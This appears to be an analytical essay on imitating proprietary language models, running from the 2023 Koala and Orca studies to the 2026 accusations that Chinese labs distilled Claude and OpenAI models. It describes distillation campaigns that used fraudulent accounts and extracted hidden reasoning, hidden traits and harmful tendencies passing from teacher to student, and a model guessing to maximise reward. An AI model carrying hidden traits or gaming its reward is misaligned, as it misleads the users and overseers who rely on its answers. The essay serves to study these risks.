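The training sequence is the most likely reason the open data helped here but not in Koala-All. A single marker labels a reply as bad but gives the model nothing to compare it with, and single markers also did poorly in Liu's own test. But the two projects also used different raters and questions, and Koala-All's extra data included Alpaca and school maths, which have no bad answers to learn from. A run that changed only the markers in Koala-All's data would settle the matter, but neither team reported one.

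Chain of Hindsight also seems unlikely to stop a model from guessing. Its raters compared replies that other models had written, so a "good" reply may still be full of facts that the student doesn't know. Success seems to depend on whether the feedback concerns the student's own answers and how it treats an admission of ignorance. Kang and colleagues showed this with reinforcement learning, giving a model 2 points for a right answer and taking away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained when that answer carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues did not test feedback on a model's own fresh answers, which they left to future work.

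### Traits that the training data do not show

A student may copy too little of what makes its teacher safe, but it may also copy traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the numbers.

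The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Koala started from LLaMA and ChatGPT did not, so Koala probably picked up little this way. A company that distils its own large model into a smaller one may be at greater risk, depending on how closely related the two models are. Such a company can't establish that the student is safe just by reading the training data.

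Training a model to behave well in some situations can also fail to improve its behaviour in others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on situations that closely resembled a safety test. Scores on that test improved, but separate audits found no matching improvement. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better. Anthropic was not copying another company's model, so the parallel with imitation is loose. But copied refusals look more like the first kind of training, because they give many examples of what to decline and little explanation of why.

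### Do safeguards survive distillation?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. This appears to contradict the 2023 toxicity result, in which student models took on their teacher's refusals.

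Both can be true if the copied data differed. ShareGPT contained whatever people had asked ChatGPT, including improper requests, so it also contained refusals. According to Anthropic, the 2026 campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Claude has little reason to refuse a request to fix a program, and a model trained on its answers can't copy refusals that the data don't contain. A developer that did collect refusals could delete them before training.

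This makes Anthropic's warning plausible, but the company published no measurements to support it, such as the number of refusals in the copied exchanges or safety tests of the resulting models. The safety of those models also depends on what safety training the three developers added themselves. And Anthropic has a stake in the matter, since it uses the campaigns in the same statement to argue for export controls on chips.

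A fair test would be to train two copies of the same base model on a teacher model's replies, one with the refusals and one without, and then give both copies harmful requests unlike any in the training data. If they behaved alike, the copied refusals would have little effect beyond the cases they cover.

Anthropic's account suggests that distillers can deliberately choose which behaviour they copy. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects.

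## 2023 to 2026: imitation and the debate over open models

### The "no moat" memo

On 4 May 2023, three weeks before the Berkeley paper came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google memo under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). The memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage over open-source developers. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) identified the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reported that it had circulated inside the company in early April.

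The memo cites Koala as evidence in its timeline of open-source advances, in an entry for 3 April headed "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference Between a 13B Open Model and ChatGPT". The entry is more accurate than its heading, because Sernau wrote that ChatGPT had a slight edge and correctly reported the result of the user study, including ties. He called the GPT-4 ratings behind Vicuna "suspect" but praised the Koala team for measuring the preferences of real people, though the team would soon question those human ratings too.

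Sernau's larger argument was that small models would overtake giant ones that took months to train, because anyone could fine-tune a small model in a day and each improvement could build on the last. He wrote that open developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He called retraining from scratch "the hard path", but the open developers could spend so little only because Meta had already trained their base models from scratch.

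### The case for building base models

Gudibande and colleagues cited the memo as an example of a growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. Their advice to open developers was almost the reverse of Sernau's. They recommended the harder work of building better base models, because if fine-tuning barely changes a model's knowledge, even a long series of quick fine-tuning runs is still limited by the base model. They also argued that a company with a lead in data, computing power or algorithms can defend it, while a company that relies on private fine-tuning data and somebody else's base model is easier to copy.

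The same reasoning implies that imitation can work well when two groups have equally capable base models. In that case, Gudibande and colleagues wrote, one group can easily mimic the persona and behaviour of the other's model without paying for expensive annotation. A company is therefore protected from imitation only while its base model is better. Imitation should become more useful as open base models improve, and by 2026 some were very good.

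Liu worked on an open base model, OpenLLaMA, a permissively licensed reproduction of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that anyone could use without Meta's restrictions. His GitHub profile features the model, and his Hugging Face profile lists him as a member of OpenLM Research, the group behind it. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" recommends this kind of project, but there is no evidence that the paper led to OpenLLaMA.

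### Orca: far more data

The first serious technical challenge came in June 2023 from Microsoft's Orca. Like Koala, it was built on LLaMA-13B. Microsoft's researchers gathered 5 million replies from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4 to questions from the FLAN collection of language tasks, instructing both models to explain their reasoning. By comparison, the Berkeley team's broad imitation set had about 87,000 examples, though many were long conversations.

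| Model | Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | AGIEval (exams for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Orca-13B | 49.7 | 41.7 |
| ChatGPT | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

Orca's makers presented this as an answer to the Berkeley paper. Gudibande and colleagues had said that matching ChatGPT broadly would take enormous datasets, with far more diverse and higher-quality data than anyone then had. The Microsoft team replied that such data was attainable. Orca therefore fits an exception the paper had already stated, but it weakens the title's claim, because a promise that someone can keep within weeks by collecting more and better data isn't obviously false.

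It is less clear how much Orca learned from its teachers. FLAN's tasks resemble benchmark questions, and Wang and colleagues had found that training LLaMA-13B on FLAN with its original answers raised its MMLU score as much as training it on ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna was trained on chat, so some of Orca's lead over it probably came from practice at answering benchmark-style questions.

### DeepSeek-R1: reasoning traces and stronger bases

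In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long reasoning trace before its final answer. It also released six smaller student models, built on Qwen and Llama base models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The students trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems. They learned by reproducing finished text, as imitation models had in 2023, but this was not model imitation in the same sense because DeepSeek owned R1, the teacher.

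For one base model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, DeepSeek also tried the obvious alternative and applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

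The distilled student won by 25.6 points in mathematics and came within about seven points of its teacher. These tests check final answers or run the code, so a confident tone does not raise the score. The results were much better than would be expected if imitation always transferred style but not content.

The 2023 paper's exceptions cover most of this result. The training concentrated on particular kinds of problem, and the base model was far stronger. Qwen2.5's developers trained it on up to 18 trillion tokens, compared with one trillion for LLaMA-13B. The exception for data fits less well, since 800,000 examples are far less data than the original training used. But the content of each example had changed. Unlike a short ChatGPT answer, a reasoning trace gives the student a method it can try on other problems, as well as a conclusion to repeat. In terms of Gao's argument about guessing,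 the trace includes part of what would otherwise have been hidden from the student.

DeepSeek's own conclusion partly supported both sides. The company considered distillation the economical way to strengthen a small model, but thought that advancing beyond the best existing models might still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a later experiment by Anthropic that compared training on full reasoning traces with training on summaries of them. Student models trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, or 8.6 points lower. These figures don't show how much distillation added overall, because they don't include the student's score before training.

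### The 2026 accusations

By 2026 the dispute had moved from academics and hobbyists to Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In February Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three of these companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, a US think tank on technology and national security. SCSP describes all these figures as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified.

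Anthropic's evidence that copying happened is fairly specific. It reported that request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If the account is accurate, ordinary use is a poor explanation for this activity. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution.

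In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described distillation as the "core" of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

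OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the reasoning that its models keep hidden from users. The company called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is a judgement about purpose. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in the security publication CyberScoop.

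China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected the US allegations on 9 September. It said that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Alibaba has issued a denial, but SCSP records it as a response to a separate allegation about chip supply.

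The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary practice, and Anthropic acknowledges that leading labs routinely distil their own models. The disagreement is over permission. Fudan University (2026), in a critical reading of a White House memo on distillation, concluded that the United States wants to keep access to frontier AI, and the competitive order around it, aligned with its own interests. That may well be the motive, but it doesn't show whether the companies did the copying.

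### How much did the copying help?

The evidence on this question is much thinner. The NSA, CISA and FBI inferred from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was central. The scale shows that the companies thought the data worth collecting, but not how much it improved their models. In their advisory, the agencies also credit distillation with significantly shorter development times and lower costs, but they give no figure for either.

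The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, which the advisory itself dates to early 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but the advisory doesn't distinguish those from the originals.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open Olmo models, tried to estimate the effect in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article written in response to Anthropic's February statement. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That is a substantial amount for fine-tuning, compared with 20 billion in the dataset for the equivalent stage of Olmo 3. He thought the copied data could meaningfully improve a model, but doubted that it was "a crucial factor" in the companies'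 abilities. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

On Lambert's assumption, even DeepSeek's negligible share comes to at least 1.5 billion tokens, ten times the largest amount the Berkeley team used in its 2023 experiment. The estimate for the other two companies is at least a thousand times that amount, and equals 15 to 40% of the text on which Meta trained LLaMA-13B. If Anthropic's count and Lambert's assumption are roughly right, collecting imitation data on something like the scale of a base model's original training is feasible after all.

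Yet imitation now contributes less to a model's abilities. Developers use distilled data mostly as a "cold start", according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra and says the company also uses distillation. The student copies enough good examples to begin solving problems, and the large gains then come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In that second stage, the model has to learn from its own attempts. Interconnects points out that another model's attempts can't replace the model's own, and that generating its own accounts for most of the computation.

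In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concluded that distillation was "becoming less impactful" for this reason. He still expected it to help when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where the lab has few good examples of its own. He also reported that the strongest teacher model is often not the best one to use. Teams building open reasoning models had struggled to improve their results by switching to the most capable teachers, and sometimes a smaller model worked better.

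Lambert's post also explains why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude. A model that learns to predict Claude's text learns its recurring phrases, including the name. The name's appearance in a model's output is good evidence that Claude's outputs reached the training data, but almost no evidence about the model's ability, since a name is a very superficial trait.

The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thought Fable 5 probably came out too late to have any effect on K3. They could both be partly right if Moonshot collected the data but had little time to use it.

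Benchmark trends fit poorly with the strongest version of the agencies' claim, though they don't settle the matter. SCSP tracks the gap between the best US and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates that the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. The advisory dates the campaigns from "at least late 2024". Most of the catching up had happened by then, and the gap grew while the alleged copying was under way. Earlier copying may have gone unrecorded, and the gap might have grown faster without distillation. SCSP itself cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

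Just Security, a US journal of law and policy, says the accusations show that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Lambert could accept that modest claim. In February, Anthropic made the stronger claim that the accused labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the published evidence doesn't establish this.

### What would happen without it

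If a model can't solve any problems at first, reinforcement learning has no successes to reward, so even a small cold start may make the later training possible. The importance of copying therefore depends on what the labs would have used instead.

Kevin Xu, a technology writer and investor, visited most of the leading Chinese labs, including the three that Anthropic accused in February, before writing *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026). He argued in his newsletter, Interconnected, that losing the ability to distil would be a temporary setback for some labs and would hurt independent companies more than the big technology firms. He thought China could build its own industry of human experts who write training data. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* agrees that the experts exist, and suggests that labs prefer to distil because it is far cheaper and easier. On this view, distilling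 gives the labs little that they couldn't eventually get another way.

Anthropic's new defences may test this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that they cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This figure can only cover extraction that Anthropic detects, and it doesn't measure the quality of anyone's models. OpenAI is also strengthening its defences, as its *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out in November. If distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, their progress should slow noticeably as these measures take hold. Data they have already collected could delay the effect, and distilling other models could weaken it.

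In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues observed that the known defences against imitation often sacrificed too much performance to be practical. According to 许, protecting its models has also required Anthropic to turn away paying customers whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens, which the company described as meaningful revenue.

Copying now also runs from Chinese models to American ones. The American company Thinking Machines trained its own base model, Inkling, then used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Kimi's terms allowed this, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's would have prohibited the same use of GPT or Claude. This is close to the use of imitation that the Berkeley paper endorsed in 2023, in which a developer that already has a strong base model imitates another model to avoid paying people to write examples.
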